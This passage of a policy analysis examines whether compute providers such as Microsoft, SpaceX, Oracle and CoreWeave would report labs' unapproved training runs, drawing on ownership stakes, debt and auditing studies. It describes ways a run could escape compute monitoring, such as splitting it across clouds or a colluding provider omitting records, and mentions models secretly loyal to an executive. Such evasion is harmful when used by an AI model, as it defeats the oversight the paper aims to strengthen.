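When Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider, it could in principle count every large run. But if Microsoft's leaders had agreed to hide one, no other provider would have had records to contradict them. A lab with several providers, like Anthropic, has more than one company keeping records. Those companies compete with one another, but that may not be enough to keep them honest.

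For an unrecorded run, however, the lab's leaders need only one willing provider. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each provider has a 10% chance of being willing to hide a run, independently of the others. With n providers, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 10% for one provider, 19% for two and 27% for three. The honest providers can do nothing about the run, because it never uses their machines. Google can't tell from its own records whether Anthropic has used 20,000 of Amazon's chips for a month without telling Anthropic's board. Even if Google knew about the use, it wouldn't find it odd, since Anthropic trains there legitimately.

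A lab could also start a run on one cloud, save the half-trained model and finish it on another, so that neither provider saw a run above the reporting threshold. Pooling the providers' records, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would reveal the true total if both providers were honest. But a provider that had agreed to hide a run would leave it out of the pool. Catching that would require evidence from outside the provider, such as the lab's payments, the power supplied to the site or an inspector's count of the chips.

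Rivalry between providers can even make supervision worse. A lab with several providers can reward the most lenient one with its next contract, and each provider knows this. The threat to leave is weaker when the lab depends on one provider, because moving can be slow. OpenAI agreed to move its software to Azure in July 2019 and still seemed to be doing so 17 months later, according to FTC staff. The staff list the difficulty of switching as a possible harm to competition, but it also gives a provider less to fear from reporting a lab. A lab that already runs its software on several makes of chip has done much of the work of switching and can leave more easily.

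Competition helps most when a provider happens to learn of a rival's false records, perhaps from an engineer who has changed jobs. Google would normally gain from exposing Amazon, but both own part of Anthropic, so the scandal would also reduce the value of Google's own stake. The newer cross-holdings weaken the incentive to expose a rival in the same way, though by unequal amounts. If a scandal cut $10 billion from OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose about $2.4 billion on its stake, whereas Amazon would lose about $0.4 billion if its stake is near 4%. Amazon would therefore be more willing than Microsoft to report OpenAI, but it can see only the jobs run on its own machines.

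On balance, several providers are better than one only if someone independent of all of them collects their records and can check that the records are complete. Otherwise, a lab has more places to hide a run, and each honest provider sees less of the lab's total compute use.

### Microsoft as a competitor

Microsoft now trains its own models as well as supplying OpenAI. In 2026 it introduced seven, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, which it says it trained without output from OpenAI's models. It also sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and said on an earnings call in April 2026 that the number of customers using both had doubled in a quarter.

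This gives Microsoft more reason to report a breach by OpenAI. Some customers who left OpenAI would buy Anthropic's models or Microsoft's own, often through Azure, so Microsoft would recover part of its loss. Microsoft staff who train large models are also better able to interpret what they see on OpenAI's machines.

But a lab has good reason to hide its work from a provider that competes with it. One provider told the FTC that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" the provider, and at least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. A lab would want to limit such a provider's access and encrypt whatever it could. The lab could defend these measures as protecting trade secrets, even if it was also hiding a breach.

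A compute provider that trains models must also follow training rules, and may have broken some. If engineers from each company have worked inside the other, each company may know of the other's shortcuts. Neither would then want to be the first to call in a regulator, so the provider would have a reason to stay silent even without payment. That reason would be strongest where both companies were under pressure to release models quickly.

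Microsoft could also delay a rival's model by falsely telling a regulator that a run looked suspicious, or by exaggerating its suspicions. OpenAI would certainly accuse it of doing so even when the report was true. Microsoft's own models therefore probably make it more willing to report OpenAI, but less able to see what OpenAI is doing and less believable when it reports. Those models are still a small business compared with OpenAI's $10 billion a quarter, so for now the contract is likely to matter more.

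### What a large shareholder has to lose

Microsoft would lose so much in a scandal that it has a reason not to help OpenAI's leaders hide a breach. That reason is strong if Microsoft discovers a secret loyalty in a model before release, especially since it builds OpenAI's models into its own products.

The argument is weaker once the damage is done, because disclosure lowers the value of the shares no matter who makes it. Suppose that news of a breach would halve OpenAI's value. Microsoft's stake would fall by about $88 billion whether Microsoft or a journalist reported the breach. By reporting it, Microsoft could avoid only the further damage to its own business from having helped to hide it.

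That further damage could be larger. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), outside investors' shares in the company were worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025. If customers learned that Microsoft had kept false records and its shares fell by 5%, its owners would lose $180 billion, more than its whole OpenAI stake is worth. With these invented losses, reporting costs a certain $88 billion, while silence costs $268 billion if exposed and nothing otherwise. Silence then costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is above about a third. If Microsoft owned no part of OpenAI, reporting would cause no loss on OpenAI shares, so even a small chance of exposure would make reporting the better choice. The stake therefore counteracts Microsoft's incentive to be honest, which in this example comes from the value of its other business.

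A provider with a large stake can also warn the lab's board privately and press for the executive's removal. This might be the quickest remedy for a secret loyalty, provided the board is independent of the executive. But the company and its shareholders would share an interest in hiding the affair from the regulator and the public. If the provider agreed with the lab's new leaders to say nothing, it would be colluding with them, even though it had helped end the original breach.

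In one known case, Microsoft had to respond to a conflict between OpenAI's board and its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. In an interview that the FTC quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had the rights, people and computing power to continue OpenAI's work if the lab disappeared. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

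Microsoft judged within days of the dispute that its investment depended more on OpenAI's chief executive and his staff than on the board that was supposed to oversee him. A provider that made the same judgement about a chief executive who had ordered an unapproved run would be slow to report him to that board. The dispute is not evidence that Microsoft would hide a breach of a training rule, because nobody has shown that it involved one and Microsoft had an obvious reason to keep OpenAI's researchers working.

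## Labs and data centres with the same owner or founder

Microsoft and OpenAI have different chief executives, so leaders at both companies would have to agree to hide an unapproved run. At SpaceX, Elon Musk runs both the lab and the data centres where it trains, so he would not need an outside provider's cooperation to hide one. This would not strictly be collusion, which takes two parties, but nobody independent would be counting the runs.

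### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk had run xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, since March 2023. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought it on 2 February 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026) called the headline valuations "essentially, made up", because Musk controlled the shareholder base that set them. In May he announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, as The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска* reported.

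SpaceX operates data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. The original Colossus is in Memphis, and Colossus II has one site there and another in Southaven, Mississippi. In May 2026 SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to the prospectus, he would hold 82.4% of the votes after the listing. Only the holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him from the board and his leadership positions, and he holds more than 90% of those shares. SpaceX's directors therefore could not dismiss him, even if they found proof of a hidden run. OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Altman, though he returned a few days later.

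A self-supplied lab also has no cloud bill from an outside company. The company's managers may still track chip use for planning or accounting, but they can change those records without a customer or supplier noticing a discrepancy.

In the earlier worked example, a provider with a 10% stake would report a skipped safety test once the chance of exposure passed about 16%, if exposure also wiped out its gains from silence. A company that owns the whole lab has no side payment to collect and no contract to lose, but the full $5 billion gain from silence is its own. If exposure wiped out that gain, reporting would pay only if

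4,000p + 200 > 5,000(1 − p)

where p is the chance of exposure and the amounts are in millions of dollars. That requires p to be above about 53%. If the company could keep the gain after exposure, even certain exposure would not be enough.

If an AI model were secretly loyal to the chief executive, the company would again gain by reporting it, but the chief executive, who benefits from that loyalty, decides what the company reports.

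Google and Meta also train models on machines they run themselves. The head of Google's lab, Google DeepMind, does not run the whole company. To hide a large training run, he would need help from the data centre managers or from Google's chief executive, who has search and cloud businesses to protect. This constrains the lab's head, but not the chief executive. Meta is closer to SpaceX because its founder is still its chief executive. All three companies now have public shareholders, who can demand financial information but don't see a list of training runs.

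### Outside labs at Colossus

SpaceX also rents machines to its competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the original site, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If all the chips were as fast as the H100s in Heim and colleagues' example, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 25 days. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres.

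The agreements also covered capacity at Colossus II. Under the prospectus terms quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could withdraw on 90 days' notice. The commitment has since grown, and payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

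Google and a smaller lab, Reflection AI, also rent compute from SpaceX, and SpaceX's AI income now comes mainly from such contracts, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported that SpaceX had also talked to Microsoft about a lease.

These tenants make it somewhat harder for SpaceX to hide a run of its own. A lab that has rented every chip in a building would notice if 60,000 of them disappeared for three months. At a shared site, an inspector could subtract the tenants' chips from the total. If a site has 500,000 chips and its tenants confirm that they are using 350,000, SpaceX can be using at most 150,000. This calculation limits the size of a hidden run, but it doesn't show whether there was one, and it depends on someone other than SpaceX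 counting the total.

The tenants might not want to help, even though they compete with Grok and would gain from a scandal. They rent from SpaceX because they are short of chips, and under the May terms SpaceX could have ended Anthropic's access with three months' notice.

SpaceX is in a more ordinary position as a supervisor of Anthropic, because the two companies have separate leaders and SpaceX has a large contract to protect. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Musk accused Anthropic's Claude models of bias in February, but after the deal in May he said the company's leaders had impressed him.

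Google can learn more about SpaceX than the other tenants can, because it is an investor and its president of global partnerships, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX counted Harrison as independent in its prospectus, noting that business between the two companies had not exceeded 5% of revenue in any of the last three years. Google now reportedly pays about $920 million a month, which would have been about 19% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. As a director, Harrison can ask questions that a tenant can't, but Musk fills his seat through his Class B shares.

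### Personal stakes in suppliers

A founder can also have an interest in both a lab and its supplier while they remain separate companies. Musk is chief executive of Tesla and owned about 20% of it in November 2025. That year, before the SpaceX merger, xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla. It bought another $303 million in the first four months of 2026, including $269 million of Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries.

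Two companies with the same founder still have separate boards and different outside shareholders, and each keeps its own record of a sale between them. To conceal how much power equipment it was buying from Tesla, xAI would have needed help from someone at Tesla. But Elon Musk runs both companies and could have ordered both to hide it.

Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director since 2010, also has a personal stake in the chips at SpaceX. He is the founder and chief executive of Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to subsidiaries of xAI. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the three lease contracts, which are worth $20.2 billion in total. The xAI subsidiaries paid Valor $885 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026.

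According to Fortune (2026), an xAI subsidiary sold the chips to Valor and leased them back for its own data centres, so Valor owned them on paper. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips and that Valor was in effect a lender holding them as security. SpaceX therefore had to record about $9 billion of debt to Valor, a director's firm. Fortune inferred that PwC had rejected the company's preferred accounting treatment. Neither SpaceX nor Valor responded to Fortune's request for comment.

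PwC's conclusion is useful for writing training rules, which should place the duty to report on whoever controls the chips. If the duty fell on the owner, a company could avoid reporting by selling the chips to a friendly investor who did not know what they were used for. The episode also shows that an outside auditor can look past the legal form of a deal, even one with a director's firm. However, PwC could determine who had control from the contracts, and contracts would not reveal what the chips were training.

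### What company law checks

A related-party transaction is a deal in which the same owner, director or executive has an interest in both companies. US securities rules require a company preparing to list its shares to disclose such deals above $120,000. SpaceX therefore reported even the $0.3 million in office rent that X, its social network, paid over four months to a subsidiary of Musk's tunnelling company.

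SpaceX also promised that its audit committee would review future deals of this kind and approve or reject them. A committee member with an interest in a deal cannot take part in the discussion or the vote. Some deals, including certain executive pay arrangements, count as approved in advance.

These rules are mainly about whether the company is getting a fair bargain. SpaceX describes its agreements with Tesla as no less favourable than it could get from an unrelated company. The rules would not require SpaceX to disclose a training run, even one that used $1 billion of computing, because a training run is not a deal with a director. SpaceX would have had to disclose a contract to rent chips to a separate xAI when it listed, but since the merger its own AI division can use the chips without a contract. The listing still increased disclosure overall, because the public learned of the Valor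 leases from the prospectus.

Shareholders who think a conflicted deal was unfair can sue. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the strictest test is "entire fairness", under which a court examines whether both the bargaining and the price were fair to the company.

Freedom Bunker's *Meet The Five Insiders Negotiating A $3.5 Trillion Tesla-SpaceX Mega-Merger Deal* (2026) summarises the best-known case involving Musk, which arose from Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar installer SolarCity. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder and sat on both companies' boards. Tesla paid $2.6 billion in its own shares. Its shareholders sued, claiming that Musk had used Tesla to rescue a company that was running out of cash. The other Tesla directors settled for $60 million without admitting fault. Musk went to trial, and a Delaware court ruled that the deal was fair.

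Gracias was also on both boards. He and Steve Jurvetson, another Tesla director at the time, are now directors of SpaceX. The SpaceX prospectus listed Jurvetson as a member of the audit committee, which reviews related-party deals.

The SolarCity shareholders could sue because they knew about the purchase and could dispute its price, but nobody can challenge a run they don't know about. Even if shareholders discovered that a lab had skipped a safety test, they might have profited from the earlier release and have no loss to claim. They would have a better case over a secret loyalty that damaged the company, but the model might already be in use by then. Members of the public, who bear much of the risk from both breaches, have no claim under these rules unless they own shares.

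A lawsuit can still reveal hidden facts. A person involved in Musk's current merger talks told the Financial Times that "every text message and email will come out". SpaceX's bylaws include an arbitration clause, one of several provisions that the Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026) raised in a letter to the company. If a similar dispute went to private arbitration under that clause, fewer messages would become public.

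### The Tesla merger talks

SpaceX and Tesla are now in talks to combine. Musk described himself as "a conflicted party" and said he could not join the discussions, according to IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal*. Each board has instead appointed a special committee. Singh lists five members, two from SpaceX and three from Tesla, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*.

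The five qualify as disinterested because they have no financial interest in the deal. But they all have long-standing ties to Musk, according to a Financial Times report cited in Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*. One person close to the talks thought it naive to think anyone could plan and negotiate the merger without him.

Tesla's shareholders provide a stronger check. The deal needs votes from more than half of all Tesla shares, and Musk controls only about a fifth of them. No comparable vote is needed for a training run. Tiarsmith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"* that the two companies had still not reached agreement in early December.

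A merger would also turn Tesla's battery sales to SpaceX into internal transfers. The two companies are developing a chip-manufacturing venture, Terafab. If they merged and Terafab succeeded, a single company could make the chips, run the data centres and train the models, which would matter for any safeguard that depends on trusting the chip maker.

Rules for one company may not cover everything its founder controls. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to own businesses that compete with it (Electrek, 2026). If SpaceX adopted strict controls on training, he could lawfully set up another lab outside the company. A training rule would therefore have to cover all the companies he controls.

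### Who could notice a hidden run

Several groups inside or near SpaceX could see part of what happens in its data centres.

| Who | What they could see | Why they might stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre engineers | Which jobs ran on which chips | Musk heads the company that employs them |
| Audit committee | What managers or its own advisers show it | Musk has the votes to replace its members |
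| Outside accountant | Chip purchases, leases and payments | SpaceX is its client |
| Valor | The equipment it has leased out and the payments on it | SpaceX owes it billions of dollars, and its founder is a SpaceX director |
| Tenants | Their own machines and any that SpaceX takes back | They need the computing power |
| Electricity supplier | Power drawn from the grid | SpaceX is a customer |

A company could protect its engineers, who know the most, by having the head of its data centres send a log of every large run straight to the audit committee, and by requiring the committee's consent before dismissing that person. At SpaceX, by contrast, Musk used to set the pay of the president, Gwynne Shotwell, and he and Shotwell together set the chief financial officer's. A new committee will now oversee executive pay in consultation with Musk. Its members include Gracias, whom SpaceX does not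 class as independent.

The audit committee oversees compliance with the law and can hire any advisers it thinks necessary. SpaceX says the laws that may apply to it include the EU's AI Act and the new frontier-AI laws in California and New York. The committee could therefore hire technical experts to check whether the company's training runs meet its legal duties. It would have less reason to enforce an internal rule that Musk had written and could change.

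It is doubtful that the committee would use these powers against Musk. The prospectus named only two members, Jurvetson and Randy Glein, with a third to follow within a year. Glein, the chair, had been an observer on SpaceX's board for more than 16 years before he became a director, according to Business Reporter. That experience may help him recognise a misleading answer, but he and Jurvetson must stand for election every year, and Musk has enough votes to decide the result.

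An outside landlord would normally know how much space and cooling a tenant uses, and a utility would know how much power it buys. Like the power meters described earlier, this information could at most give an upper limit on the amount of computing. Even that limit would be wrong if the site generated some of its own electricity, and SpaceX lists gas turbines and diesel generators among the equipment for which its facilities need permits. An inspector would have to meter on-site generators as well as the grid connection.

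Data centres in space would have no landlord or utility. SpaceX has filed plans to launch a million satellites for computing, and Anthropic has expressed interest in developing orbital capacity with it. One of Musk's share awards pays out only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. These plans are far from complete, but if they succeed, a regulator could not send an inspector to count the chips and would depend on SpaceX's records or evidence from the hardware itself.

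## Dependence on one customer: Oracle, CoreWeave and paid auditors

A provider can depend on a lab without owning any of it. Oracle, the database and cloud company, and CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, both have very large contracts with OpenAI, but neither is among its main shareholders. In the condition for when reporting pays, their stake in the lab, e, is close to zero, so the business they would lose by reporting, M, matters most. In the earlier example M was only the profit on a contract, but a company that has borrowed heavily to serve one customer could lose far more.

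### CoreWeave's largest customers

US companies must publish the share of revenue from any customer that accounts for more than 10% of it, but they don't have to name the customer, and CoreWeave identifies its customers by letter. In the quarter to September 2026, its largest customer accounted for 30% of revenue and the next largest for 24%, according to Sean's *Customer Concentration, Explained* (2026), which takes the figures from the company's filing. CoreWeave (2026) reported 45% and 20% for the first quarter of that year.

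| Quarter ending | Largest customer's share | Second-largest customer's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 72% | Under 10% |
| September 2025 | 67% | Under 10% |
| March 2026 | 45% | 20% |
| June 2026 | 36% | 26% |
| September 2026 | 30% | 24% |

CoreWeave has become less dependent on one customer, mainly because its total revenue has grown so fast. Its largest customer paid about $915 million in the quarter to September 2025 and about $1.1 billion in the same quarter a year later. These may be different companies, because CoreWeave's filings identify customers by letter and the same letter can refer to a different customer in the next filing. Contracts signed in advance supply 98% of its revenue, so it has very little other business to fall back on.

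The letters don't give OpenAI's share of this. In November 2025 CoreWeave (2025) put OpenAI's total commitments at up to about $22.4 billion, including a new deal worth up to $6.5 billion. The total equaled 40% of CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue at the time. The backlog has since grown to $132.5 billion, and the same commitments would be 17% of it. OpenAI's share could be lower, because CoreWeave has already delivered some of the computing, or higher, because CoreWeave (2026) lists OpenAI among the customers that expanded their business with it in the third quarter.

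CoreWeave's other customers include Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). Having Microsoft as a customer makes supervision harder, because a cloud company can pass the machines it rents from CoreWeave on to a lab. CoreWeave might then run the machines and count the hours without knowing which lab was using them.

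### Oracle's backlog and borrowing

Oracle has a larger contract with OpenAI than CoreWeave does, and a larger business of its own to protect. In its results for the year to May 2026, Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $638 billion, more than four times the figure a year earlier.

Oracle doesn't say how much of its backlog comes from OpenAI. In 2025 GuruFocus reported a $300 billion agreement between the two companies and attributed a $317 billion rise in Oracle's backlog to it. The rise is larger than the agreement, so some of it probably came from other customers. If the full $300 billion were still outstanding, OpenAI would account for 47% of the latest backlog. The agreement reportedly runs for about five years, which averages about $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's revenue in the year before it signed.

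Oracle has to build most of the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them. It raised $18 billion in September 2025 and, according to GuruFocus, was in talks to raise another $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. In the year to May 2026 its operations brought in $32 billion in cash, but it spent so much on construction that it finished $23.7 billion short.

These loans depend on OpenAI in different ways. Oracle must repay its ordinary bonds from whatever income it has, including that of its database business. It made a net profit of $17 billion last year, so it could probably survive the loss of OpenAI, though with half-empty buildings and a large debt. CoreWeave has no comparable business. CNA reports that CoreWeave has never made a profit, that it owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, and that its interest bill for that quarter was four times its operating profit.

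### Suspending the customer that repays the loan

CoreWeave describes part of its funding as "financing backed by customer contracts". In these loans, a provider signs a contract with a customer, borrows against it to buy chips, and repays the lender from the customer's payments. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that committed contracts give lenders "something concrete to lend against".

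If the provider suspends the customer, it may stop receiving payments while still having to repay its loan. Losing its largest customer for one quarter would have turned CoreWeave's operating profit of $207 million into a loss of about $890 million if its costs had stayed the same, before $846 million of interest. The lab's leaders can work this out as easily as the provider's can, so they would have little reason to believe a threat to suspend the lab over an unapproved training run.

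A contract could make the threat more believable by requiring the lab to keep paying while it is suspended for its own breach. Without such a clause, the lab might argue that it owes nothing for machines it can't use. CoreWeave's definition of its backlog makes the revenue conditional on delivering the service and keeping it available. But even a lab that had promised to pay might run out of money if it couldn't serve its customers. The provider could avoid this by refusing only to start new training runs and leaving the machines that serve the lab's users running.

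Reporting a breach is less risky for the provider than suspending the lab, because a report doesn't by itself stop the lab's payments. Of the roles Heim and colleagues propose, a heavily indebted provider is therefore better suited to keeping and verifying records than to enforcement. A rule could require the provider to report breaches and leave the decision to suspend to a regulator that owes no money on the chips.

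A provider that owns no shares in a lab has interests closer to a lender's than to those of a shareholder such as Microsoft. CoreWeave gains little if a lab skips a safety test and releases a model a month early, because the lab pays the same rent either way, but it could lose billions if the lab failed. So it has less reason than a shareholder to help with a commercial shortcut, and a strong reason to hide any breach that would ruin the lab if it became public. A secret loyalty discovered in a model after its release might be such a breach.

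### How scarcity affects both sides

The lab would also struggle to leave. In August 2026 Intrator called CoreWeave's near-term capacity "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). In 2025, when a developer fell behind schedule on one of CoreWeave's data centres, the customer waiting for it accepted a later delivery date and extended the contract. According to Fortune (2025), CoreWeave kept the full value of the deal. A lab that puts up with a late data centre because it can't find another would probably also put up with an honest report, at least until it had somewhere else to go.

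Scarcity also makes it easier for the provider to replace the lab. Intrator said in November that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

Suppose CoreWeave reports its largest customer and the customer leaves at once. CoreWeave then loses about $12 million in revenue for each day the customer's capacity sits idle. With the other figures from the earlier example and no equity stake, reporting is worth $600 million, while silence is worth $100 million plus the revenue CoreWeave would lose by reporting. Reporting therefore pays if CoreWeave can find a new tenant at the same price within about six weeks.

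A provider might even profit from replacing a lab with a new tenant. Gulf News reported that rents for CoreWeave's older chips had risen by 30% to 50% in a single quarter. If the new tenant paid 30% more than the lab had, the extra rent would make up for a month's vacancy in less than four months. At such prices, a provider could be tempted to falsely accuse a lab to get out of a contract signed when rents were lower.

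But this reassurance depends on the market. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 40% in the month before its November results, as investors worried about its debt and an AI bubble. If a scandal at a leading lab frightened other buyers, CoreWeave would have to look for a new tenant when fewer were available. Its lenders might also reject a new tenant that was less creditworthy than the one whose contract they had approved.

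CoreWeave increasingly relies on its customers for cash, so the lab's leaders can also offer it payment in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that customers paid the company $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter of 2026, and calls them its "key lender". CoreWeave expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

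A lab could make a side payment to a compute provider by paying it early, which would look like ordinary finance. CoreWeave pays roughly 7% a year on its debt, judging by its interest bill. If a lab paid it $1 billion one year early, CoreWeave would save about $70 million in interest. A lab could also punish a provider by refusing to pay early.

Hera Hyeonseo Lee calls labs and cloud companies "too entangled to fail". In *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (2026), Lee proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require providers to publish how much of their cloud revenue comes from companies in which they hold equity, debt or convertible instruments. This would expose Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, but it could miss Oracle's and CoreWeave's, because OpenAI is mainly their customer. A rule requiring providers to name every customer above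 10% of revenue or backlog, whether or not they own part of it, would be more useful for judging whether a provider can supervise a lab.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Accounting researchers have studied for decades whether this kind of dependence changes what a supervisor reports. A company normally chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts.

In 2000 the American energy trader Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in its 2001 financial year, so Enron accounted for only about 0.6% of it. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the career of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, depended heavily on it.

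In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. A memo of the meeting recorded their worries about Enron's accounting and noted that fees from Enron might one day reach $100 million a year. The following month Andersen took Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron's affairs after the company complained about him.

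Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen staff had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had almost no business left.

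Andersen had put $9.3 billion of annual revenue at risk for a client worth $52 million a year. Comparing one year of each, the firm stood to lose more than it gained by keeping quiet if the chance of ruin was higher than about 0.6%. Its Houston partners approved the accounts anyway, most likely because they had more to lose from offending Enron than their colleagues elsewhere did. This isn't proven, since Andersen said that Enron had withheld information from it, and the criminal case was about the shredding of documents.

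A client's share of a cloud provider's total revenue can therefore understate how much the provider's managers depend on that client. OpenAI accounts for about a tenth of Microsoft's revenue, but it may account for nearly all the work of the managers who look after its contract. If those managers also decide what to report, Microsoft's income from other businesses will give them little reason to report honestly. The people who monitor training should instead answer to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the lab's orders. This would help less at CoreWeave, because the whole company depends on its largest customers.

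### Studies of important clients

Andersen became famous because it failed, so its case can't show how auditors usually treat large clients. J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis examined that question shortly before Enron collapsed, in *Does Size Matter?* (2001). They studied thousands of US companies audited by the five largest accounting firms, and estimated how important each company was to its auditor's local office. They then looked for two signs of leniency: accounting adjustments that raised the company's reported profits, and auditors' failure to warn that a struggling company might not survive.

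Reynolds and Francis found no evidence that audit offices were more lenient with their most important clients. If anything, the offices were stricter, perhaps because the failure of a large client brings bigger lawsuits and does more harm to an auditor's reputation. They had to estimate a client's importance from its sales, because US companies did not yet publish their audit fees. They also could not tell whether any particular set of accounts was true.

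*Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (2010), by Shimin Chen, Sunny Sun and Donghui Wu, suggests that whether auditors go easier on important clients depends on what happens to auditors who get caught. The study covers individual Chinese auditors from 1995 to 2004. Until 2000, they were less likely to criticise the accounts of clients who mattered more to them. That tendency disappeared after China tightened its regulation of auditors and gave investors stronger legal protection.

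Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, provide some evidence in the other direction. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

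These studies suggest that dependence on a client is most dangerous when the supervisor has little to fear from exposure. Cloud providers have good reason to worry about their reputations, but they have no history of lawsuits over false training records to make them cautious. In that respect they are more like the Chinese auditors of the 1990s than the American ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues measured false reporting directly by sending people to check the auditors' work. Their experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator.

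The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. As safeguards, the rules barred an auditor from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the average factory paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

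The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
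- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust from the boilers), they reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. They reported 7% of factories over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

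Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The same auditors reported more truthfully for factories that did not choose or pay them than for factories that did, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people.

Six months after the last audits, the factories' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most. They had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

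Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher fees alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because factories could still choose whom to hire.

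### Applying the audit evidence to data centres

In Gujarat, many auditors seem to have invented figures partly because real measurements cost more than the fee. A cloud provider already measures chip use for billing, so it doesn't have this reason to invent figures. False reporting might therefore be rarer among providers, but any that occurred would more likely be deliberate.

Two of the four changes would be hard to copy. Nobody could assign labs to providers at random each year, because a lab can't move its training as easily as a factory changes auditors. The other change is paying for the monitoring from a central fund. This removes most of an auditor's conflict of interest, because his income comes from audit fees, but a lab would still pay its provider for computing. CoreWeave's largest customer pays it over $1 billion a quarter for computing, and any monitoring fee would be too small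 to offset that.

Paying for accuracy has the same weakness if the money goes to the company, though it might influence the provider's monitoring staff. An independent inspector could be randomly assigned and centrally paid, as auditors were in Gujarat.

Back-checks would carry over best to AI training. A second engineer who visits a factory ten days later can usually still measure its emissions, but a training run may be over by then, leaving only the provider's own records. The inspector would have to arrive during the run or use meters that the provider could not alter.

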